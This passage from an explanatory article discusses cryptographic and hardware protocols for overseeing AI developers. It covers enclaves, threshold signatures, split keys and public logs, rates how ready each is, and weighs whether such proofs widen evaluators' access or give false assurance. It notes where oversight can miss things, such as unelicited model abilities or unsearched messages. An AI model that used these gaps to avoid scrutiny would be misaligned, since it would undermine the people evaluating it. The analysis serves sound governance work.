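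The developers could first try the model on made-up pairs of techniques. If it got 300 in a row right, they could be 95% confident that it was wrong less than 1% of the time on similar pairs. That result wouldn't apply to a dishonest developer's submission, because they would choose a pair unlike the ones tested.

An answer limited to one of two words reveals at most one bit about the other side's secret, so a hundred questions reveal at most a hundred bits. Even one bit may be too much if the question is whether a company has had a particular accident.

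### How ready are these protocols?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to oversee AI models after training. Fifteen use technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself. The last column below uses Ansari's four grades: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), needs research (five to ten years) and speculative. The ratings are rough estimates and not Ansari's.

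| Role | Protocol | Residual trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor who identifies models and records | Commitments made during training, and enclaves | The developer recorded everything; the chip maker | Near-term |
| Auditor who judges the danger | None | The auditor's skill and independence | |
| Developer who alone can deploy a model | Threshold signatures that servers check | The keyholders; the servers; whoever explains the decision | Near-term |
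| Developer who alone holds the weights | A split decryption key, used inside an enclave | Nobody kept another copy; the chip maker | Near-term for one company, needs research between rival states |
| Developer who alone can start a training run | Jointly signed licences that chips check | The chip maker; a complete list of chips | Needs research |
| Developer who keeps its own record | A public log with independent witnesses | The entries are true; someone reads them and can act | Deployable now, but without a way to force complete entries |
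| Go-between for confidential comparisons | An AI model in an enclave | The model's ability and impartiality; the chip maker | Near-term between partners, speculative between enemies |

### Deeper access or false assurance?

Supporters expect such protocols to give evaluators more access. Reuters reports that AI companies worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work. If an evaluator could run an agreed program on the developer's records inside an enclave and take away only the answer, the developer would risk less by opening those records. Rival companies might also agree more readily to slow down if each could check that the others had done so. The argument is weaker when a company wants to hide something embarrassing, because a protocol that revealed it would be as unwelcome as an evaluator who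 did.

Sceptics worry that a valid proof will make a weak safety case look strong. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluations rely on assumptions, such as that the evaluators have thought of all the important threats and have drawn out the model's full abilities. It argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, and that regulators should require developers to halt if they can't justify them. DigiNotar's yearly audit certificate shows how official-looking evidence about one thing can reassure people about another.

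Proofs could also replace open-ended investigation. Von Arx values conversations with employees because "they help you find your blind spots." An evaluator who receives only proofs gets answers only to questions they already thought to ask. For example, an evaluator could use an enclave to search a company's Slack messages for "monitor disabled", but the search would miss an engineer's message that the dashboard had been quiet since Tuesday.

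The sceptics' worry is most serious where a developer offers proofs instead of access. Evaluators with little bargaining power may have to accept such an offer. If SecureBio had spent one of its four business days with Astra checking cryptographic commitments, it would have had three left to look for dangerous abilities. A contract could guard against this by guaranteeing a set number of working days and the right to interview staff, regardless of any cryptographic evidence the developer provides.
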